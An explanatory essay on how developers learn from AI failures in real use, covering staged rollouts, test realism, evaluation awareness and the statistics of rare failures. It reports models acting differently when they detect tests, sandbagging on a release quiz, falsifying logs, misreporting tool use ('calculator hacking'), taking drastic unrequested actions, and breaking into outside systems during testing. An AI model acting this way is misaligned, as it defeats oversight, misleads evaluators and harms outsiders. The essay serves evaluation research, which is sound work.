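# Learning from AI deployment failures while limiting the harm

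## The problem of learning from failure in use

Developers test artificial intelligence (AI) systems before release, but users still run into failures that the tests missed. Learning from these failures means gathering evidence of what goes wrong in real use, then repairing the system or withdrawing it. Tests before release harm nobody, but the testers choose the inputs and the setting, which may not resemble those the system will meet later. Real use provides the actual inputs and setting, but failures there harm people.

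The mismatch between tests and use is measurable. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that changing only a test's format can shift a model's measured safety by about 5–20 percentage points. Models have also become better at telling a test from real use, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so testing could miss a dangerous capability.

### The Collingridge dilemma

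David Collingridge, a British historian of science, described the general problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) sets out his argument. People can avoid a technology's harms only if they know what the harms are while they can still change the technology. Early on, they can change it but know too little about its effects. By the time the effects are plain, "control has become costly and slow". Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 engineers could easily have altered its design, but nobody could foresee air pollution or the harm from leaded petrol. Decades later everyone could see the damage, but other technologies had come to depend on the car as it was.

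Collingridge's dilemma concerns whole technologies. A single AI release is easier to reverse, because a company can often put the previous model back within hours. But this does not undo the harm users have already suffered, and the longer a release runs, the more businesses and people come to rely on it. Governments face a wider version of the dilemma, which Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". Rules made too early may entrench ineffective measures, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people unprotected.

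Collingridge had little hope for better prediction. He advised making decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply and then undo the damage at little expense. Releasing a chatbot to one user in a hundred and watching the results closely fits that advice. Croy objects that ease of correction costs money, and that early in a technology's life nobody can tell how much of it is worth paying for, because its value depends on how frequent and severe the mistakes will be. The objection has some force for AI, because a developer deciding how long to hold a release at one per cent of users needs a rough idea of the failure rate, which is what the small release should reveal. Croy answers that prediction comes in degrees. On that view, a harmless test can justify a small release, and what the developer learns from the small release can justify a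 larger one.

The record since 1980 partly supports this middle position. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, points to civil aviation and nuclear power, where operators have kept disasters rare despite poor early knowledge of how the systems could fail. It attributes this to layers of redundant safeguards, a small number of sites or highly standardised designs, and competent organisations that learn from minor failures before major ones occur. It also counts "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities" among the hard cases, and a general-purpose chatbot seems much closer to that description than to a reactor.

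### From failure to harm

A small-claims case in Canada shows how a chatbot's failure can harm a customer. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The airline's policy excluded claims after travel. Moffatt bought two flights for $1,630.36, applied for the reduction and did not get it. In the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the adjudicator rejected the airline's argument that it was not liable for what its chatbot told customers, and awarded $650.88 in damages. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) reported that chatbots still invent plausible company policies.

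Deployment is putting a system into real use, where people may act on its outputs, as Air Canada did when it opened its chatbot to customers. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) adopts the standard engineering definition of a failure as a system's inability to perform a required function within specified limits. The chatbot's 90-day answer was clearly a failure because it contradicted the airline's written policy. Many chatbot outputs can't be checked against a written standard, so someone has to judge whether the system failed.

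An incident is a failure in use that caused harm, here the money that Moffatt spent believing that part of it would be refunded. A near miss is a failure in use that could have caused harm but did not. The chatbot's answer linked to the airline's page on bereavement travel, which stated the policy correctly. A customer who received the same wrong answer but followed the link and reconsidered the booking would have had a near miss, even though the chatbot failed in the same way. Near misses therefore provide much of the same information about a system as incidents do, without the harm.

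Exposure is the number of people, cases or messages that a system's failures can affect. For the faulty answer, it is the number of customers who asked about bereavement fares while the chatbot was giving that answer. A single court case over Moffatt's loss cannot show whether ten customers asked, which would suggest a serious defect, or a hundred thousand asked and nearly all got the right answer, which would suggest a rare one.

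Official definitions of an AI incident differ, mostly over whether to include near misses. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) reserves the term for actual harm. Its paper *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) classifies near misses as "AI hazards" and counts financial loss as harm to property, so Moffatt's case would qualify as an incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares this definition with others. The European Union's AI Act requires reports only of "serious" incidents, also defined mainly by harm that has happened. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, accepts "near harm" as well. California's law on frontier models covers one kind of event before any injury occurs, when a model deceives its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic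 risk.

What people can learn from AI failures depends on which events they record and how they count them. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for tracking near misses in AI, although such tracking is routine in mature high-risk industries. They also leave open whether a recurring failure should count as one incident or many. If Air Canada's chatbot misled forty customers in the same way, a database could record one incident for the defect or forty for the people harmed.

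### Five methods and two questions

Several methods are meant to provide realistic evidence with less harm. One is the red-team exercise, in which people or programs deliberately try to make a system fail. A tester might pose as a grieving customer and press an airline's chatbot with awkward dates and half-true claims about the airline's policy.

Shadow deployment means running a system on live inputs while withholding its outputs from everyone who could act on them. Customers would ask the airline questions as usual and get answers from staff, while the new chatbot's answers went into a log. Hospitals call this a silent trial because clinicians do not see the system's predictions.

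In a replay test, researchers give a new model recorded inputs from an earlier release and examine its answers. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes the company's version, called deployment simulation, in which researchers take recent conversations, remove the older model's reply and have the unreleased model write a new one.

In a staged rollout, the developer releases the system to a small share of users first and adds a check before each increase. The developer compares this first group, called the canary group, with users of the old version. If the new version does worse, the developer can roll it back, returning users to the previous version. OpenAI did this in April 2025 with an update that had made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering.

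An incident database collects reports of failures in use, usually without any count of how often people used the system. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2020) introduced the AI Incident Database, modeled on aviation's records, and argued that companies were repeating one another's mistakes because they had no shared record of them.

Two questions separate the methods: where do the inputs come from, and who bears the consequences of the outputs?

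| Method | Where the inputs come from | Who bears the consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Red-team exercise | Testers invent them | Nobody outside the test |
| Shadow deployment | Live use | Nobody, while the outputs stay hidden |
| Replay test | Records of an earlier release | Nobody, if the model cannot act on real systems |
| Staged rollout | Live use | The users who have the new version, and anyone their actions affect |
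| Incident database | Live use, filtered by who reports | Everyone exposed, before the report arrives |

Withholding the outputs from users prevents harm but leaves no evidence of how people would act on them. A shadow deployment of Air Canada's chatbot could have revealed the faulty 90-day answer if someone had checked the log against the policy. It could not have shown how many customers would follow the link and how many would book a flight. Whether a failure becomes a near miss or an incident depends on the customer's response, so no method that hides the outputs can directly measure how often failures lead to harm.

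AI agents use tools and take actions as well as write text, so it takes extra work to keep their tests from affecting anything outside the test. An agent that replays a recorded task with live tools might change real files. OpenAI calls this potentially dangerous and instead has a second model imitate the tools' responses.

### Discovery, estimation and repair

Developers want evidence from deployment so they can discover new kinds of failure, estimate how often known kinds occur, and confirm that repairs worked. A method can work well for one of these purposes and badly for another.

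Discovering new kinds of failure depends on variety, and on someone noticing a problem that nobody had listed. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) count a failure as a new kind if the repairs already in place would not deal with it. User reports are well suited to finding such failures because, as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes, a reporting system can reveal new sources of risk without regulators having to name the harms in advance. Red-team exercises are useful too, especially for failures too rare to turn up in an ordinary sample. OpenAI points out that a fault that occurs once in ten million conversations will probably not appear in a run of one million.

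To estimate how often a system fails, the developer needs to know how many cases it handled and to have a fair sample of them. Red-team results are not a fair sample, because the testers were trying to cause failures. If a chatbot gives in to the tester in 30 of 100 hostile conversations, that does not mean it fails 30 per cent of its customers. Incident databases usually do not show how many cases the system handled. Shadow deployment, replay tests and staged rollout can all provide both the count and the sample, though the sample's fairness depends on which cases or users the developer includes.

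A replay test can reveal that a behaviour exists but badly underestimate how often it occurs. One example is "calculator hacking", in which an OpenAI model used its browser tool to do arithmetic and presented the step as a web search. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the full paper on OpenAI's method, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) found in a retrospective analysis that a replay test would have exposed the behaviour before GPT-5.1 was released. For the later GPT-5.4, the same method predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the rate in real use was 35.2, about 21 times the predicted rate.

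Confirming a repair requires recreating the conditions that produced the failure. In February 2023 an Air Canada representative told Moffatt that the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. The simplest check would be to ask the chatbot the same question again. A better one would replay a large set of recorded questions about refunds and fares, since a change that corrects one answer can spoil others, and a customer who words the question differently may still get the old mistake. An incident database is more useful for detecting a failed repair than for confirming a successful one, because a new report of the same failure shows that the repair did not hold, but a lack of reports may only mean that nobody complained.

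### Lessons from software, medical devices and weapons

Evidence on how well these methods work for AI is recent, but three older fields have used similar methods for much longer. Software companies, for example, release new versions constantly, often to a few users first, and can withdraw a bad version quickly. AI systems reach people as software, so much of this process carries over directly, but thorough testing means something different for AI. Li and colleagues observe that software testers generally aim to cover the range of possible inputs and outputs, whereas testers of an AI system aim to cover the way people will actually use it. Nobody can list everything a customer might type to a chatbot, so a tester has to know which requests are common.

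Medical devices are a useful comparison because their failures injure people, sometimes years after treatment, and regulators have long required manufacturers to report harm. Many AI tools are themselves medical devices, though *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites a finding that only 9% of the AI tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration have a plan for surveillance after deployment. A hip implant, however, stays as its maker built it, so ten years of records describe the same object. AI developers keep changing both data and models, as *Our Success with Artificial intelligence Hinges on How We Learn from Failures*, from the US non-profit research organisation MITRE, stresses, so a record of last year's failures may describe a system that no longer exists.

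Armed forces face an especially hard version of the problem because they must judge in peacetime how equipment will perform against an enemy who is trying to defeat it. They have suffered badly when they tested too little, as when the US Navy entered the Second World War with torpedoes it had hardly ever fired with live warheads. AI systems also face opponents, including fraudsters and people who try to talk a chatbot out of its rules. But a weapon has a stated mission and a trained crew, so the designers of a trial can specify most of what it must do and who will operate it. A public chatbot has no stated mission or trained operators, and MITRE warns that people new to AI tend to trust it too much.

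## What makes a test realistic

A test is realistic to the degree that it matches real use. Six features of real use matter: the inputs, the surroundings and tools, the users' reactions, the opponents, the exact version of the system, and the system's lack of awareness that it is being tested. A test can still mislead if it gets only one of these wrong.

### The six parts of realism

Suppose Air Canada had tested its chatbot on the live website before release by hiring people to act as customers and type in questions that staff had written from the policy manual. Only the inputs would be unrealistic, but the test could still miss the faulty 90-day answer. Staff who know the policy tend to write complete questions about one rule at a time, while a grieving customer may leave out the travel date or mix up two rules.

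Models can also recognise a test by its unusual inputs. For *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute built a close imitation of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Their first tests used ordinary tasks drawn from their own staff's sessions. When asked to pick out the test from a pair of sessions, one test and one real, the best model was right 62% of the time and most did worse than guessing. The models recognised the tests much more easily when the tasks offered a chance to sabotage AI safety research.

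Unrealistic surroundings or tools can make a test unrealistic even when the rest of it is realistic. A chatbot might get real customers' questions while connected to a practice copy of the booking system, which always responds at once and contains no half-cancelled bookings. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) started simulated coding sessions with the first messages of 50 real ones, then had a model make up the results of every tool. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 judged the simulation more realistic than the original in fewer than one comparison in five, even after the researchers applied their best single technique for making it convincing. The later user messages were also simulated, so the tools may not be the only reason the simulations seemed less realistic.

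A test can give a coding agent a real task, real code and working tools, but still leave out the user who reads the half-finished work, has second thoughts and interrupts. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research*, a 2026 paper, criticises the field for this omission. According to the paper, practical use reveals different bottlenecks from those that developers of fully automatic agents emphasise. One bottleneck in practical use is keeping the agent's understanding of the task in line with the user's.

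A trial open only to invited customers has no opponents, even if it is realistic in other ways, because those customers have no reason to cheat the airline. After a public release, somebody may lie about a death in the family, find the wording that gets the chatbot to promise a refund, and post that wording online. Opponents matter so much to the armed forces that US law defines an operational test as one held under realistic combat conditions.

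Testing a different version of a model from the one released can give a very wrong estimate of how the released model behaves. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent records values above a permitted limit and comes under pressure to falsify the log. In this scenario, a version of OpenAI's o3 that had not yet had safety training misbehaved in 95.2% of runs, compared with 0.7% for the o3 that OpenAI released.

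Keeping the system unaware of the test is probably the hardest part of realism to achieve, because a slip in any other part can give the test away. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) isolated this part by taking a task that invited cheating and adding one line to tell the model that the environment belonged to a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. The earlier Fable 5.1's rate hardly changed, from 57% to 53%. The result is tentative and comes from a single task, but it suggests that revealing the test distorts results more than it used to.

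### Realism and representativeness

A sample is representative if each kind of case appears in it about as often as in real use. Realism is a separate property, which is how closely each case matches the real thing. An airline could realistically stage a snowstorm that closes Toronto's airport, using messages from a past storm and a booking system under the same strain, but this would not show how the chatbot does in an ordinary week. Ten thousand conversations drawn at random from ordinary weeks would be representative of those weeks and might include no storm at all. Williams and colleagues also list unrepresentative inputs and models' awareness of being tested as separate faults of traditional tests.

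The rarity of a situation can be a clue that it is a test. Suppose ten emergencies of one kind happen in a year of real use and the developer stages 1,000 more. A model that assumed every such emergency was a test would be right 99% of the time, however realistic the staging. Souly and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem. Many of the risks they study arise only in high-stakes tasks that models probably do not do yet, so a model could reasonably suspect a test from the task alone. They add that if these tasks were equally common in tests and in use, the model would be suspicious in both, and the test would still be a fair guide to its behavior in use.

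### Measuring evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, or its reasoning as if it were being tested. Researchers mostly measure it by asking models to classify transcripts or by reading what models write while reasoning.

Joe Needham and colleagues (2025) made the first systematic attempt to measure how well models distinguish tests from real use, in *Large language models often know when they are being evaluated*. They collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, some from tests and some from real use, and asked nine leading models which were which. They asked every model the same five questions. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports the scores as AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition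 gives 1. The best score was 0.83 overall, and 0.95 for transcripts of agents using tools.

*EvalDetectBench* repeated the exercise with 12 newer models and 746 new transcripts. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model in each of the three commercial families did best. These scores are not directly comparable with Needham's, because both the transcripts and the questions changed. A set of questions tuned to one model understated other models' ability by up to 0.08. The choice of transcripts also matters. Every model rated real sessions written by Claude Opus 4.5 as more lifelike than real sessions written by other models, so some apparent test detection is a reaction to writing style. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the level of American models within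 a few months.

Asking a model whether it is being tested gives something close to an upper bound on how often it would recognise a test unprompted, because a model that cannot recognise a test when someone raises the possibility is unlikely to do so on its own. This assumes that the model answers honestly, which nobody has yet found a way to check.

Reading a model's reasoning gives only a lower bound on how often it recognises a test, since it can recognise one without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites the UK institute's results for two successive Anthropic models. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of tests, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5, but it mentioned a test unprompted in only 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0%. A developer who only read the reasoning would have concluded that awareness was falling. The trade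 publication Forkast reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol voiced awareness in 16% of samples, against 43% for a version of GPT-5.5, but that difference also may not mean that it recognised fewer tests.

Researchers with access to a model's internals can look for awareness of being tested that the model doesn't express in its output. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examined six models with downloadable weights. In each, a simple statistical readout of the internal activity could separate test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7. But at least 93.9% of each model's outputs contained no sign of awareness, and the readout was barely correlated with what the model wrote about any given prompt.

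### How awareness changes behaviour

Bronson Schoen and colleagues found in 2025 that models can behave differently when they recognise a test. OpenAI's o3 sometimes wrote remarks such as "This looks like a test of alignment", and this reasoning causally affected how often it misbehaved. Marius Hobbhahn, whose organisation Apollo Research tests models for deception, reported in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025) that covert misbehaviour fell as awareness rose. On that evidence, tests make models look safer than they are. Schoen and Nitishinskaya later traced o3's remarks to a stretch of its training that contained no alignment tests. Over that stretch, the rate at which o3 explicitly mentioned being tested in alignment tests rose from 2% to 20.6%.

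Developers have since cited the effect in their system cards, the reports they publish on a model's tests, as a reason to distrust some results. The blogger Simon Willison quotes the card for Claude Haiku 4.5, in which Anthropic withheld full results from scenarios about blackmail, murder and framing someone for a crime. The model had remarked on the test so often that Anthropic did not trust its behaviour there to represent what it would do in a real emergency. Heidari and colleagues note that in another case an outside evaluator declined to give any verdict on a model for the same reason.

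Anthropic suppressed the internal signals of awareness in a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of the system card, the model then cooperated more with people trying to misuse it, but deception and power-seeking changed little. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's readings of internal activity connected awareness to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The blogger cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the card gives little idea of how those choices changed. The objection seems fair, because readers cannot correct the results for awareness without knowing which way it changed the model's choices.

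Capability scores can also be distorted when a model recognises a test. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model, while searching the web for hard-to-find facts, recognised which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers.

Models do not always behave better in tests, though. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) at OpenAI studied how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six models did worse in the safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for had a large effect. Correct and incorrect descriptions moved the success rate in opposite directions. These findings do not necessarily contradict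 the Fable 5.2 result, since peralice's added line also stated what the benchmark measured. They do mean that a tester cannot mark down a good result by a standard amount.

### Making simulated tests harder to recognise

Ahlqvist and colleagues tried to reduce awareness by improving the tests. They used Petri, an open-source tool in which one model, the auditor, tests another, the target. The auditor starts from a short instruction, such as to see whether the target will help cover up wrongdoing. It then plays the user and invents the results of the target's tool calls. To measure realism, the researchers showed a fresh copy of the target one audit transcript and one real transcript and asked which was more realistic. The audit's realism win rate is the share of comparisons in which the target picked the audit transcript. A rate of 50% would mean that it picked audit and real transcripts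 equally often.

Their first technique, critique refinement, spends extra computing on each of the auditor's moves:

1. The auditor drafts its next message or tool result.
2. A copy of the target criticises the draft and suggests how to make it read more like real use.
3. The auditor rewrites the draft.
4. Another copy of the target compares the two versions and keeps the more lifelike one.

In the main experiment, the auditor wrote four drafts of every move and put each through two rounds of criticism. A knockout tournament between the four resulting drafts then decided which one the audit continued with.

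The second technique is to run the target model in a real harness, the software that gives a coding agent's model its instructions and tools. Petri normally uses an invented harness, whereas DISH (Deployment-Imitating SWE-Agent Harness) uses Claude Code for Anthropic's models, Codex CLI for OpenAI's and Gemini CLI for Google's. DISH intercepts the traffic between harness and model, so the auditor still controls what the target sees, but the instructions, tool definitions and reminders come from the actual product.

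The researchers tested critique refinement on 149 scenarios, and DISH on 12 coding scenarios and a rephrased version of each. Both methods raised the realism win rate for every target tested.

| Target model | Standard Petri, all scenarios | With critique refinement | Standard Petri, coding | With DISH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | 9% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | – | – | 1% | 2% |
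| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | 2% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | 0.1% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | 1% | 3% |

The relative gains are large, but most of the final numbers are small. After critique refinement, Opus 4.8 still picked the real transcript in 93 comparisons out of 100. The DISH gains were statistically significant only for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5. In coding scenarios, the two techniques together beat either one alone for every target, and GPT-5.5 reached 9%. Critique refinement, unlike DISH alone, also reduced how often targets mentioned a test, though GPT-5.5 had rarely done so to begin with.

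Refining the audits also changed the misbehaviour they found. In the standard audits the harm was often obvious, and Sonnet 4.6 refused to take part. In the refined audits the harm was part of routine work for a plausible boss, and Sonnet 4.6 went along with it more, often after noting the problem in its reasoning. GPT-5.5's overall score for concerning behaviour fell. Much of its misbehaviour in the standard audits had been drastic action that nobody had asked for, such as emailing a regulator after discovering blatant wrongdoing, and the refined audits never created such situations. An unrealistic test can therefore find failures that would seldom occur in use while missing more common ones.

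As the auditor's moves became more natural, they drifted away from the behaviour the audit was meant to probe. On a scale from 0 to 1, adherence to the original instruction fell from 0.88 to 0.73 for GPT-5.5, and by less for the other models. The gains in realism held up when the researchers looked only at audits that had stayed on course. Much longer ordinary audits, using a similar amount of computing, produced more alarming behaviour but were less realistic, so a tester who wants to find any failure at all may do better without the refinement. Another concern is that critique refinement lets the target help write its own test. The researchers saw no sign of a model exploiting this, but they did not investigate it in depth.

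All of these audits use invented conversations. Replaying recorded ones avoids much of the difficulty, and when Williams and colleagues did this, they found awareness rates close to those in real traffic.

### When less realism is better

A test is most realistic when it runs in the real world, but there it can cause the harm it was meant to study. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations during security tests. The models were doing a "capture-the-flag" exercise, in which the player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner, Irregular, left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic found the break-ins by reviewing more than 141,000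 test runs, after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had, during testing, reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

One of the three, Claude Mythos 5, worked hard to get malicious software onto PyPI, the public site that supplies most programs and add-ons written in Python. It repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it believed it was in a simulation. Anthropic later judged that the model had had clear evidence to the contrary, and treated the case as serious misalignment. Evaluation awareness usually worries testers because it may make a model behave too well. Here a mistaken belief in a test accompanied reckless behaviour, with real consequences for outsiders. Testers need surroundings that look real to the model but keep its actions from reaching anyone else. Imitation tools do this but are somewhat less realistic, as the simulated coding sessions show. When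 a model is attacking computer systems, the added safety clearly justifies the loss of realism.

Artificial tests are also better at isolating a cause. Schoen and Nitishinskaya used a quiz in which o3 learned that it was being evaluated and that scoring above a certain threshold would block its release. In a second version, scoring below the threshold would block it. As training went on, the model's reasoning about the evaluation increased a lot in the first version but not in the second. No customer would send either quiz, but the two differ in only one condition, so the increase can be attributed to the model having a reason to underperform, not just to knowing it was being tested.

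Souly and colleagues built their sabotage scenarios on the same principle, with four factors they could change separately: the goal of the research, its method, whether it threatened to replace the model, and whether a user was present. Two Claude models often refused to help, and varying these factors showed that the research goal was generally responsible. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) proposes a similar experiment that would keep the model fixed and change only the software around it, from a plain chatbot to one that has to get its plan confirmed before acting. In real sessions, such conditions tend to change together. A user with a different research goal will often use a different method too, so even a large sample of natural sessions may not show whether the model was refusing the goal or the method.

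## How much exposure it takes to notice a rare failure

Even a perfectly realistic test will probably miss a rare failure if it covers too few cases. Suppose a chatbot fails in a proportion p of conversations, and the conversations are independent. The chance that one conversation goes well is 1 − p, so the chance that n conversations all go well is (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing at least one failure is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^n.

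A fault that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 9.5% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. The chance rises to 63% in a sample of ten million and 95% in a sample of 30 million.

### The rule of three

If a developer has seen no failures in n conversations, the usual 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. The bound is the failure rate p at which n conversations without a failure would have only a 5% chance of happening. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because for small p the left side is close to e^(−pn) and the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the developer has seen one failure, the bound rises to about 4.7/n.

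One million conversations without a failure give an upper bound of three failures per million. At that rate, a service that handles 100 million conversations a day could still fail up to 300 times a day.

The rule also assumes that the sample resembles real use and that reviewers recognise every failure in it. If they recognise only half of the failures they read, the bound doubles to 6/n.

### OpenAI's detection threshold

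Williams and colleagues needed such a bound when they audited about 700,000 samples of real ChatGPT traffic for new kinds of misbehaviour after the release of GPT-5.4. They assumed that there were at most ten new kinds and that their audit would find any that appeared at least ten times in the samples. They wanted at most a 5% chance of missing any kind whose rate was at or above the threshold.

Dividing the 5% among ten kinds of misbehaviour leaves 0.5% for each. The threshold is then the rate at which one kind has a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. That rate is about 20 expected appearances in 700,000, or about 2.9 per 100,000.

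The rule of three would give a threshold of 0.43 per 100,000 for the same sample, nearly seven times lower. Most of the difference comes from requiring ten appearances. If one appearance were enough, allowing for ten kinds of misbehaviour would raise the threshold only to 0.76 per 100,000. The requirement also makes the audit unreliable below the threshold, because a misbehaviour at half the threshold rate would have a 46% chance of appearing fewer than ten times.

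The audit found no new kind of misbehaviour, but at 100 million responses a day, a kind just under the threshold would occur more than 2,800 times daily. The weakest assumption is probably that the audit finds everything that appears ten times. The evidence for it, which the researchers describe as limited, is that the same sort of audit would have caught calculator hacking, which was fairly common.

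### Self-driving cars and flight software

The amount of testing required can be impractical, as *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) showed for self-driving cars. Crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven in 2013. By the rule of three, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's test fleet covered about 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015.

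Showing that the cars are safe takes the fewest miles if they cause no deaths. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. Precision depends on the number of deaths counted, so a developer who insisted on 20% precision from road use alone would have to accept about 96 deaths, however safe the car was. An 80% chance of proving that the cars are 20% safer than human drivers would take 11 billion miles, and the same chance of proving a 5% improvement would take 215 billion. More common harms are much easier to measure. Reported injuries occur 77 times per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars match human drivers, and the fleet could drive that in two months.

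*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post on a system safety mailing list, objects that this reasoning ignores everything known about a car except its mileage. Nobody would put such a car on the road without earlier reasons for confidence, so the author and colleagues calculate how much the driving adds to that confidence. The correction is fair and can reduce the mileage needed. But the post concedes that strong claims remain hard to prove and that the answer depends heavily on people's initial confidence. For a chatbot, much of that initial confidence would come from pre-release tests, which may be unrealistic.

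Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached a similar conclusion at NASA about software that controls aircraft. The usual requirement was a failure probability of about one in a billion for a flight of up to ten hours. For ten-hour flights, this means a single copy would run for 1.14 million years on average before it failed. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut this to 114 years, but the total running time would still be ten billion hours.

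Butler and Finelli also examined two shortcuts. One is to fix bugs as they appear, fit a curve to the falling failure rate and extend it. For one program, the curve implied that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs, and that finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years. The other shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and have the versions vote. Multiplying the versions' failure rates gives a tiny chance that two fail together, but the calculation is valid only if they fail independently. An experiment with 27 versions of one program found far more shared failures than independence would predict. Testers could run a three-version system for a century without seeing a shared failure and still overestimate its reliability a thousandfold. AI developers risk the same error if they multiply the miss rates of two safeguards, such as a model's training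 to refuse and a separate monitor, because one strange request may defeat both.

Systems that receive inputs rarely but can be tested quickly are an exception. If a program handles one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, the 1.14 million years of testing shrink to 1.32 years. AI developers can similarly run recorded conversations in bulk, but a person or a program must still judge every answer, and Butler and Finelli warn that checking an answer often takes longer than producing it.

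### The harm before a rollback

If testing misses a failure, the developer has to learn about it from use. The expected number of failures before the old version returns has two parts:

failures = (reports needed ÷ chance that a failure is reported) + (failures per day × days from alarm to rollback)

Suppose a service handles 100 million messages a day and a new version fails once in 100,000 messages. Users report 10% of failures, the developer raises an alarm at the fifth report, and rollback takes one day. The fifth report comes after 50 failures on average, whatever the size of the rollout. During the day it takes to roll back, 10 more failures occur if the new version handles 1% of messages, and 1,000 more if it handles all of them.

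| Share of messages on the new version | Average time to the alarm | Failures before the alarm | Failures during the delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50 days | 50 | 1 | 51 |
| 1% | 5 days | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| 10% | 12 hours | 50 | 100 | 150 |
| 100% | 72 minutes | 50 | 1,000 | 1,050 |

The small rollout prevents 990 failures, all of them during the delay between detecting the problem and rolling back. Detection itself takes longer with the small rollout, five days instead of 72 minutes. If the developer could roll back instantly, both releases would cause about 50 failures. With a delay of one hour, the full release would cause about 92.

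The saving also depends on keeping the rollout small for long enough. In one week at 1%, the developer would expect seven reports, but would have a 17% chance of getting fewer than five and expanding the release anyway. For a failure that occurs once in ten million messages, the same week has a 93% chance of producing no reports. The small rollout is not much use against such a failure, but a full release would not be much worse, since it would produce only about ten failures during the day's delay.

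The 10% reporting rate is an assumption, and real rates vary widely. Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that 25% of injuries and 60% of crashes on American roads go unreported. Chatbot users may not know that a failure has happened. In calculator hacking, for example, the sum could be right even though the model had not done the search it appeared to do. If users reported only one failure in 1,000, about 5,000 failures would occur before the alarm. The 1% rollout would then have 5,010 failures in total and the full release 6,000, so starting small would prevent only about a sixth of the failures. Better detection would help much more. An automatic monitor that caught half of all failures would reduce the number before the alarm to ten.

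False reports make the alarm harder to interpret. Suppose users of any version wrongly report this failure once in a million messages. At 1%, the developer would then receive one false report a day and, if the fault is real, one true report. An alarm set at five reports would go off about every five days even for a version without the fault. To keep the chance of a false alarm below 5% in a week, the developer would have to wait for 13 reports. If the fault is real, 13 reports would take about six and a half days to arrive, and 65 failures would occur in that time. In 36% of weeks, fewer than 13 reports would arrive. If false reports outnumbered true ones by ten to one, about 400 failures would have to occur before the developer could clearly distinguish the extra reports from normal variation in false ones.

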